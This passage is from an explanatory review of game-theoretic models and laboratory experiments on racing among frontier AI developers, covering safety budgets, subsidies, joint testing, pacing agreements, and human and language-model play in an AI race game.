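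*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds a similar proportion in a model where the safety budget is fixed, so laboratories can respond only by racing faster. In its baseline scenario, three laboratories each put half of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept their old pace, the risk would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements tested, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. The scenario is illustrative, and its 75% baseline comes from another group's judgment rather than from data.

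More safety work doesn't automatically slow a race either. When every laboratory in the same model must put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, risk falls to 53.6%, but the laboratories raise capability research from 50% to 75%. They take the computing power for both increases from what they had used to serve customers. A collaboration that agreed on a minimum safety investment but didn't restrict release dates could have a similar effect.

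### Help for one firm

Jensen and colleagues focus mainly on subsidies, which can make computing power cheaper for one firm than for another. A large enough subsidy to a single firm can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals practically cannot compete and it is free to concentrate on safety. This assumes that the prize has a fixed size. If performance had value of its own, the winner might keep trying to increase it.

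A small subsidy can make matters worse. When safety and performance conflict strongly, narrowing the gap between two firms encourages both to cut corners on safety, so a subsidy does more good if it goes to the more productive firm. If higher performance instead makes a system easier to keep safe, firms have little reason to cut corners in a close race, and subsidizing the less productive firm works better.

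Jensen and colleagues call a firm safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. In their model, subsidizing a firm that is much more safety-conscious than its competitor usually reduces risk, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it.

These subsidies lower the price of all computing power, so a firm can spend the savings on performance. Even money or tools that work only for safety can free up resources. If a leading developer gave a rival a finished set of safety tests, the rival could switch the computers it uses for testing to training. Depending on how far apart the two were, the gift might make the race closer as well as make the rival's systems safer.

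### The number of firms in the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed. AGI then arrives sooner on average and is more likely to be catastrophic.

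They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, which race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the danger reverses at the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, more resources can reduce the danger because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

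Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't model shared testing, but their result applies to it fairly directly. If two developers stop duplicating each other's tests, each frees staff and computing power for other uses, much as if it had received extra resources. In a market with few firms, some of these savings would go back into safety, but in a market with many, they would mainly go into racing faster. The chance of catastrophe could then rise even if the shared tests worked perfectly.

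Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from a credible commitment to slower, safer development, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too, making safety efforts complements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, however, finds that when one laboratory holds back a little, its rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is large relative to what each surviving laboratory keeps. If the prize is relatively small, they speed up. With three laboratories, the threshold is a prize three times as large as what each keeps, which is also the value in the paper's main scenario.

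### Restrictions set by the most reckless firm

An earlier model by one of the same economists, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), gives the opposite result on the number of firms. In this model, safety costs no money. Each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology, for instance how much an AI system may do independently, and a less restricted system competes better. A catastrophe for everybody occurs if any system's freedom reaches some unknown level, so the risk depends only on the least restricted system.

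A firm whose system is more restricted than a rival's can loosen it to the rival's level and compete better without adding any risk, so all firms end up with the same restrictions, however differently they feel about the danger. The firm that values winning most determines how safe that common level can be, because it is the most tempted to loosen its restrictions further. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, because one firm's restraint achieves nothing if its rivals have none.

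An example with invented values shows how shared knowledge might work in this model. Suppose that freedom up to level 1 carries no risk of catastrophe, and each further unit adds 10 percentage points. Suppose also that each firm's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its freedom, and that the benefit of winning is half as large as the harm from a catastrophe. The safest level that two firms can sustain is then 1.83, with a risk of 8.3%.

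| | Level of freedom | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 1.83 | 8.3% |
| Five firms | 1.40 | 4.0% |
| Two firms, sharing halves the danger of each further unit | 3.50 | 12.5% |
| Two firms, sharing raises the completely safe level to 2 | 2.00 | 0% |

Both kinds of shared knowledge lead the firms to loosen their restrictions, so by that measure their own safety effort falls. Risk rises when the knowledge makes recklessness half as dangerous, because the firms go three times as far beyond the safe level. The risk disappears when the knowledge makes more freedom completely safe. Going further would still add 10 points of risk per unit, but the same step from a starting level of 2 would give a firm a smaller relative advantage.

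In Polborn's model, firms do not share safety knowledge and cannot make binding agreements. The model still suggests that if the most reckless developer is outside a coalition of careful developers, each member has a reason to loosen its own restrictions to match, whatever the members have agreed. Sharing safety knowledge with the outsider could help only if it made restraint more attractive to that firm.

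Five firms are safer than two in the example because, with more rivals, a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to change who wins. Polborn finds that two is the most dangerous number of competitors when firms value winning little compared with surviving. In the later model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, more firms make the race more dangerous because they split a fixed pool of resources, and each shifts its smaller share towards speed. More teams also increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model when nobody knows the teams' capabilities. AI safety requires scarce staff and computing power, and it also requires firms to leave powerful features switched off. The advantages of a small group of collaborating developers therefore depend on which requirement matters more.

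### Sharing in exchange for restraint

A few models include deliberate sharing. Jensen and colleagues describe one by Stafford and Trager, inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard leaves the race in return. The leader has an incentive to offer this if the two are not too close in capability. Unlike pooling safety findings, this bargain removes a competitor, so the leader has less reason to respond to the extra safety by moving faster. Between companies, though, a promise to abandon a product in exchange for technology would be hard to distinguish from an agreement to divide the market.

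*Who's Driving?* (2025) models cooperation on AGI and assumes that shared safety investments, such as systems for verifying what others are doing, become more valuable as more developers join. This reverses the usual free-rider problem. Cooperation can then be the best choice for everyone, but only with credible verification, penalties that increase with the offence, and controls on who may enter the field. Without these conditions, a developer could take the shared tools and race.

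Sharing capability findings could slow a race more than sharing safety findings. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if all laboratories publish their capability research immediately, their best models improve together. No laboratory can get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger that it bears in full, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In the main scenario, that pace lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Sharing only safety findings doesn't have this effect, because a head start remains worth as much as before. Real publication would fall well short of this ideal, because a laboratory that published after a delay would keep its lead during the delay, some research would stay private, and foreign rivals could use whatever was published.

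## Models in which joint testing reveals what rivals are doing

Testing a rival's models shows a developer how capable they are and how well their safeguards work, though it reveals far less than reading the rival's unpublished research would. This information matters to a developer deciding whether to slow down, because if it does so alone, it may lose customers while its rival creates the danger anyway. It risks much less if it can see that the rival is also slowing down and can speed up again when the rival does.

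In most of the race models so far, each firm chooses once and can't respond to what it later learns. Firms can base their restraint on what they see a rival do only in a model where they choose repeatedly.

### Pausing until safety catches up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI systems, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

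Development itself costs nothing. A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate

exp(α·A − β·B)

Here α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers that profit. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing. Firms that race always go at full speed. When pacing firms are level with each other and with the threshold, they advance only as fast as safety does. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait for it.

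Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of racing raises capability by 1, safety advances half as fast, α is 0.4, β is 0.3, and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. A firm that races instead of pacing then adds 20 percentage points a year to its own profit growth and takes 15 points from its rival's. If both race, each is only 5 points better off. These numbers give the two limits that decide the outcome:

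(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.05 and (1 − g)α = 0.20

The table assumes that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the firms are above the threshold. Its values are in years of current profit.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Behaviour that can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | Either |
| 25% | 10 | 3.3 | Pacing |

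When the risk is below 5%, each firm can guarantee itself at least what it would get if both raced, by racing. That is more than it would get if both paced, so the firms cannot keep pacing permanently even if each can see exactly what the other is doing. Between 5% and 20%, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Above 20%, a firm with a small lead would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races, because the safe interval is worth more than the ground it loses.

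In the middle range, whether a firm gains by slowing down depends on how its rival responds. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.345 times its initial yearly profit if it races immediately. If it waits for its rival to catch up, it earns 0.340 if the two then race and about 0.37 if they pace instead.

A trigger strategy like the one in Cheikbossian's contests can sustain pacing in this range. Both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. This requires each firm to see what the other is doing.

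Fudenberg and Koh prove that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome for firms that start level at the threshold if the risk is low and the firms are impatient enough. In the invented example, they would have to value next year's profit at less than a tenth of this year's. For more patient firms, low risk still rules out permanent pacing, but the proof doesn't rule out every temporary slowdown.

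Even when firms could sustain pacing, they may be too far ahead of safety to start. In the example, at a yearly risk of 12%, two equally advanced firms will pause if safety would catch up in less than about four years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because pausing would mean forgoing years of growth while their existing systems remained dangerous.

Shared safety knowledge could push these firms toward pacing or toward racing. Suppose the yearly risk above the threshold is 12%. If pooled research raises the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall to 2% and 8%, so only pacing can last. If a shared fix instead cuts the risk to 4%, permanent pacing is no longer possible, and two firms that had been pacing at no risk may start racing at a yearly risk of 4%, an extreme form of risk compensation. Faster safety progress doesn't always end racing. If the risk grows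 in proportion to the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### Models that rivals can't see

Companies usually have models in development that their competitors haven't seen. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model becomes visible, profitable and potentially dangerous only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly starts racing gains ground for the whole delay before its rival can respond. In the invented example, a one-year delay gives the firm a lead equal to six months of racing, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

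The table shows the longest delay at which the two firms can still sustain pacing.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 6% | 8 months |
| 8% | 2 years |
| 12% | 4.9 years |
| 20% or more | No limit |

Early disclosure matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. At a risk of 6%, firms with a one-year delay could sustain pacing only if they let each other see models several months before release, but at 12% they could sustain it without this early access. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator based at the company.

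Joint testing of released models, like that between OpenAI and Anthropic, would not shorten the delay in seeing what rivals are doing, because rivals can already see those models. Such tests can show how careful a competitor is with the products it sells, but they are unlikely to expose a secret race. Earlier access wouldn't guarantee restraint, because in this version of the game-theoretic model, all developers racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is.

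A firm may also wait to see its rival stop before stopping itself. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can't restart development once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, stopping is more attractive because its rival will notice and can respond. But when the news arrives late, each firm wants to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. In the model, this delay pushes the technology further and raises the risk of ruin.

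In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that the other is rational. With too little trust, the firms always race until disaster strikes. With a moderate amount, they may either do that or stop immediately. A competitor's test results are only indirect evidence of its rationality, since a company can have well-protected models but managers who would never stop first.

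The time available to respond to cheating can also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop advancing AI while their computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheating country could overtake the other, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the main example, this happens after about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. If both countries also commit to the same verified increase in safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months instead of 19, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less attractive.

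These dates depend on assumed national payoffs, and Gan doesn't model companies. The problem could be worse for companies, though. The two countries in the example start six months apart, and the leading AI developers are probably closer than that, so a rival would need less time to get ahead.

### Finding out that a rival is close

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that knowing more about a rival can increase the danger, whereas in the models discussed so far it only helped. The paper is about states racing to build a powerful military technology, such as advanced AI, but its model extends the one by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each competitor has a random capability and gives up some of it for safety.

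Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1, the better performer always wins, and each competitor considers a rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster (enmity of 0.9). If competitors know only their own capability, one with capability x chooses a safety level of x/1.9. If they also know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

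| Leader's and laggard's capabilities | Disaster risk, rival's capability hidden | Disaster risk, both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 47% | 0% |

A leader cuts its precautions sharply if it discovers a close rival, but it can be completely safe if it discovers that it is far ahead. These effects nearly cancel across all possible pairs, with an average risk of 65% when capabilities are hidden and 63% when they are known. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead, the average risk is 30% when they are hidden and 38% when they are known, so revealing them makes the race more dangerous.

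Luck changes the comparison. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a contest rule in which a small lead raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it:

chance that competitor 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

Here k is a competitor's performance, meaning its capability minus what it gives up for safety, and m is how decisive the race is, meaning how much a lead counts compared with luck. In the main simulation, revealing capabilities makes the race more dangerous only when m is above about 6. At that value, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. When a lead counts for less, competitors that know they are close still have little to gain from cutting corners. Weak competitors that don't know their rivals' capabilities cut more corners, because they suspect they are behind.

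A developer also learns about its own models from a joint test, which isn't necessarily good for safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that competitors that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' are always at least as safe as those that know only their own. In the example with capabilities from 0 to 1, the risk is 44% for the first group and 65% for the second. But developers already test their own models extensively, so a rival's tests probably add little to this effect.

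Two episodes from the Cold War illustrate the opposing effects. In the late 1950s the United States believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rapidly built its own. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. When the Soviets launched Sputnik in 1957, the Americans learned that they were behind in a close race to put a satellite into orbit, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had been content to run slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence for it.

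In another version of the model, the danger depends on both the winner's and the loser's precautions, for instance because both conduct risky tests. When both count equally and neither competitor knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each competitor in the example cuts its precautions by 45%, and the risk of disaster rises from 44% to 69%. Each bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions but gets only part of the protection. This resembles free riding on shared safety work, except that a rival's precautions here replace part of a competitor's own protection instead of adding to it.

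In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively conclude that revealing capabilities helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh comes largely from timing. Competitors in the 2023 model choose their precautions once, so a leader that discovers a rival is close behind can't offer to slow down if the rival does. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information may have a different effect when competitors can make agreements and respond to each other over time. A single exchange of test results could therefore lead two close developers to speed up, whereas regular testing, with enough warning before each release, gives them a chance to restrain each other. Regular testing can still do harm late in a race, if a final burst of effort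 would decide the winner.

### Restraint by one laboratory or by all three

The gains from restraint also depend on how many developers take part. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares restraint by one laboratory with a common rule for all three. Its scenario runs from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. When all three race, each chooses 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

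In this scenario, a racing laboratory that delays alone by one month loses 2.75% of its expected value. Receiving profits later accounts for 0.25 points of this loss, and a smaller chance of winning the market accounts for the other 2.5. Delaying alone reduces the industry's accumulated risk by only a third as much as a delay by all three laboratories. A laboratory will therefore delay alone only if a joint delay would reduce that risk by at least three times 2.75 points, or about 8.3 points. If all three delay together, none becomes less likely to win the market, so a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

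The table shows the chance of catastrophe when one laboratory or all three reduce their capability research.

| Research share after restraint | Rivals' share if only one holds back | Risk if only one holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row shows the share that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff. One laboratory's restraint achieves 27–30% of what a common rule would, even though its rivals also slow down slightly. The common rule in the last row would lengthen the period from 18 months to 69, which companies might not accept. If they accepted at most 12 months' delay, the best common rule would lower the risk to 47%.

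A promise to follow the rule wouldn't be enough, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up while the others complied. The laboratories would need a way to detect this and respond, which the model lacks because each laboratory sets its research share only once. A pledge that covers safety controls but not speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, doesn't slow the race in this model.

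If the laboratories published their capability research immediately and in full, they would slow to the same pace without an agreement on speed. Much of this effect comes from removing the advantage of arriving first, which alone would cut the share of their computing power used for research to 0.33% and the risk to 12%.

Joint testing leaves that advantage in place, because a laboratory that sees a competitor's test scores learns roughly where the competitor stands but not how to build the same model. Testing could still help laboratories check whether the others are following a common rule, if it covered internal models and happened often enough.

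### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader may also be able to get a laggard to show restraint in exchange for technology, as in Stafford and Trager's model. According to its public summary, *The IAEA Solution*, neither side needs to be able to monitor the other perfectly.

Sharing technology can sustain an agreement where money wouldn't. If the leader promised only regular payments, it might stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to threaten it. Shared discoveries keep the laggard able to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honor the agreement.

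When the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is very far behind poses little threat, so the leader has less reason to offer the bargain. A laggard that is almost level has a good chance of winning, so it has less reason to accept. The leader also has to know roughly how far behind the laggard is, which it could learn from joint testing. The gap between the closest AI developers may be too small for such a bargain, so it may be more plausible between a leading developer and one a generation behind.

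### What this means for safety budgets

The two 2026 models that compare racing with restraint among companies do not directly predict how much a firm will spend on safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances at a fixed speed without any spending by firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* fixes each laboratory's safety work at 5% of its computing power. It must fix this share because serving customers earns a laboratory nothing in the model, so a laboratory that could choose would move all the computing power it uses to serve them into safety.

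The common rule in that model still makes everyone much safer, because safety research has 69 months instead of 18 to produce results. Each laboratory moves computing power from capability research to customers and keeps its safety share at 5%. Its own safety effort therefore rises when measured by time before release, even though its safety budget as a share of computing power doesn't change.

A small extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests how visible restraint might affect safety spending. Suppose a safety programme in the invented example above could raise the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.6. If the firms are racing, the programme is worth nothing to them, because they are above the threshold either way and face the same yearly risk. If they are pacing, safety limits how fast they can go, and the programme raises the value of each firm from 10 years of current profit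 to 11.1. Joint testing that moved firms from racing to pacing would therefore give both a new reason to invest in safety research.

The two firms could still free ride. Suppose the programme costs 1.5 years of one firm's profit and is worth 1.1 years' profit to each firm, so neither would pay for it from a separate budget. With a joint budget, each would pay 0.75 years' profit for a benefit of 1.1.

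## Laboratory experiments on joint effort and racing

In the models, every firm chooses whatever earns it the most, but people in experiments often invest when free riding would earn them more, or overspend to win. Experiments can therefore test whether the predicted cuts in effort appear when real people make the decisions.

### Research that also helps a competitor

Suetens (2008), in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, tested a version of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model on 114 students at Tilburg University. Each student ran a firm and faced the same anonymous competitor throughout. The two chose their research levels seven times and set prices for five rounds after each choice. Each unit of research lowered the firm's own unit cost by 1. It had no effect on the competitor's cost in some pairs (a spillover rate of 0) and lowered it by the same amount in others (a rate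 of 1). In this version of the model, a joint budget produces more research than separate budgets when the spillover rate is above 0.43, rather than above one half, so the two rates fall on either side of the threshold.

Some pairs could also sign binding contracts that committed both firms to the same amount of research. No pair could make an agreement about prices. The table compares the predictions, which assume competitive prices, with the average choices. The contract columns include rounds in which a pair could have signed a contract but didn't.

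| | Predicted, separate budgets | Observed, no contracts allowed | Predicted, joint budget | Observed, contracts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own research, no spillover | 17.4 | 19.9 | 9.5 | 20.1 |
| Own research, full spillover | 4.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 17.4 |
| Total cost reduction, full spillover | 9.6 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 34.8 |

In pairs with full spillovers and no contracts, the firms were pooling their results. Each did about half as much research as firms whose work stayed private, but it also got all of its competitor's research, so its total cost reduction was 21.2, slightly more than the 19.9 for firms that shared nothing. The model predicted that the total would fall by almost half. If cost reduction stands for safety, participants' own effort fell much as a critic of pooling would fear, but their effective safety hardly changed.

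Some of the fall in research is probably a response to higher costs, because Suetens also doubled the cost of the same amount of research when it spilled over.

Allowing contracts raised each firm's research by about 64% when spillovers were full. Without spillovers, the predicted cut of almost half did not appear in the average. Pairs signed fewer contracts in that condition, though those that signed reduced their research somewhat.

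Communication alone may be enough to produce cooperation when spillovers are high. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Voluntary R&D cooperation in experimental duopoly markets*, Suetens let some participants communicate. When spillovers were complete, those who communicated moved towards the joint-budget level of research. In all other cases, participants moved towards the level the model predicts for separate budgets. Suetens reports that binding contracts had a broader effect in a 2005 experiment without a pricing stage, producing cooperation both with and without full spillovers.

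This difference is good for safety because AI developers can talk to each other far more easily than they can write enforceable contracts about safety budgets. If developers behave like the students, talk could support a joint budget that raises research, while an agreement to do less research would need a contract.

### From joint research to higher prices

Suetens mainly asked whether firms that cooperate on research also stop competing on price. She measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that would maximise the pair's joint profit, given their research.

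| | No spillover | Full spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts not allowed | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Contracts allowed, none signed | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Contract signed | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Prices moved almost halfway to full collusion after a pair signed a research contract, although the contract didn't mention prices and the participants couldn't discuss them. The 20 pairs that had rounds both with and without a contract colluded clearly more in the rounds with one. In another treatment, participants changed partners after every research decision. They colluded less overall, but collusion still rose when partners signed a contract.

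Suetens decided which pairs could sign contracts, but those pairs were free not to. Pairs that were getting on well may have been more likely both to sign and to keep prices high, so the contract may have caused only part of the difference. Comparing results within pairs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because relations between two players can improve or worsen during a game.

High prices could also explain some of the extra research. With full spillovers, pairs that signed contracts agreed to more research than would have maximised their joint profit. Suetens suggests they may have used generous research contracts to signal that they were willing to keep prices high. In that case, the gain from joint budgeting in the laboratory partly depended on customers paying more.

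The harm to customers from price collusion can outweigh the gain from joint research. In Suetens's model with full spillovers, the combined benefit to customers and firms is 4,658 without cooperation, 5,004 if the firms cooperate only on research, and 4,088 if they also collude fully on price. The students colluded only partly, so the actual benefit would lie between the last two figures. Cooperation among AI developers could likewise improve safety research while making access to their systems more expensive.

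### Overspending in contests between groups

Contest theory predicts that if every member of the winning group gets the same prize, a group's total effort doesn't depend on its size. Abbink, Brandts, Herrmann and Orzen tested this in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2010) by comparing contests between individuals with contests between groups of four. Individuals spent much more than predicted, and groups spent even more.

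In another treatment, group members could see each other's contributions and pay to reduce each other's earnings. Theory predicts that this makes no difference, since a selfish player wouldn't pay to punish anyone, but groups spent even more. Punishing free riders often makes everyone better off in experiments where a group produces something useful. In a contest it mostly wasted money, because both groups spent more and only one could win.

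Sheremeta's survey *Behavior in Group Contests* (2018) reports that most group contest experiments find more effort than theory predicts, and that effort varies widely within groups. The theory is better at predicting whether a rule change will raise or lower effort, except for changes in group size.

*Brothers in Arms*, by Ke, Konrad and Morath, tested the alliance puzzle with an experiment in which two allies fought an outsider and, in some treatments, then had to fight each other for the prize. Allies who expected to fight each other didn't noticeably hold back against the outsider, contrary to Esteban and Sákovics's model, but their solidarity faded quickly once they had beaten it. Two AI developers that collaborate against a third might therefore put more into the joint work than the models suggest, and stop soon after the third falls behind.

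Participants in all of these contests spent money to win and could not harm anyone by winning too fast. Whether such extra effort would make AI systems safer therefore depends on whether the prize rewards safety or speed.

### The rules of the AI race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses an online game about the choice between speed and safety. Two participants each play a company and choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moves the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The participants choose at the same time, then see each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

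Each company also earns 1 point per round if both are safe and 2 points if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe company earns 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tie split the prize.

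Unsafe choices build up a private risk:

risk of a setback = maximum risk × (number of unsafe choices / number of rounds)

The maximum is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A company that wins or ties loses everything it earned in the race if it suffers a setback. A company that loses the race faces no such risk, however many unsafe choices it made.

The table works out one company's average earnings, in points, for a race of exactly nine rounds.

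| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Against a rival that always plays safe, a company can win with a single unsafe choice, which carries a risk of only 10% even when the maximum risk is 90%. Some unsafe play is therefore tempting in every treatment. But if both companies play unsafe every time, they lose more than half of their earnings when the maximum risk is 60% and almost all when it is 90%.

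### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, participants made unsafe choices 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no such difference. They added the 10% treatment after seeing that participants weren't behaving as their original model predicted.

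The opponent's last move predicted how safely participants played. Among participants who had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Participants' choices between safer and riskier gambles before the race did not predict how safely they played.

This pattern would make safety efforts strategic complements and support the idea that developers will hold back if they can see their rivals doing so. But the estimate is less firm than it looks, because some pairs may contain two reckless people, who would appear to copy each other without doing so. In the analysis the researchers planned in advance, which accounts for each pair's general tendency, the estimated effect is less than half as large and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

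The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out how the participant played in the first round. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, it was those ahead who were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another.

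The researchers did not assign players to be ahead or behind, and unsafe choices put a player ahead. They describe all the results on opponents and position as exploratory, meaning they looked for these results after their planned tests had failed.

The rules may also exaggerate any effect of falling behind. A trailing player has little to lose from unsafe choices, because only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback. But a trailing AI developer can still cause an accident by releasing a dangerous system. The game also leaves out harm to anyone else, so it cannot show how people would treat a danger they shared with their rival.

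### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the race, pairing each model with a copy of itself. Such experiments are cheap to run, and if the models behaved like people, researchers could use them to test many forms of collaboration. The table shows how often different players chose unsafe development. Its first row gives the main-setting prediction of Fernández Domingos and Han's strategy model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. The figures for people exclude the first round.

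| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither the people nor any of these language models showed the sudden switch to safety that the strategy model predicts at the highest risk. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the human results only by adding a lot of random behaviour to their model.

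GPT-5.4 nano came closest to the human averages, but the opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of people's next choices, was one of the worst predictors of the model's. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its opponent about as strongly as people did, yet it was unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds, compared with 56% for people. Each model's play also varied much less than people's did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human participants, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

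Telling a model that it was a risk-seeking executive rather than a very cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A developer's willingness to take risks in such a simulation therefore depends mostly on the researcher's prompt.

It's also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22%. They didn't report the same test for the larger models in the comparison, which may well have done better.

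Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5 nano made unsafe choices 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. Race models give conflicting predictions about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. These figures don't settle the question, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

### No test yet of pooled safety work in a race

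None of these experiments lets competitors in a race pool their safety work, and no other published experiment seems to. Suetens's participants could share research and plan it together, but their research only lowered costs. In the AI race game, a player's safe choices don't protect anyone else, so players can't free-ride on each other's safety.

Two other designs partly resemble safety collaboration among rival AI developers. In *Cooperation Spillovers And Price Competition In Experimental Markets*, sellers can jointly fund a research project that reduces their costs, much as AI developers might fund a common safety laboratory, and then compete on price. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) study patent races in which firms have absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge, which firms in simpler races lack. Neither design includes a danger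 that grows with speed, so neither can show risk compensation.

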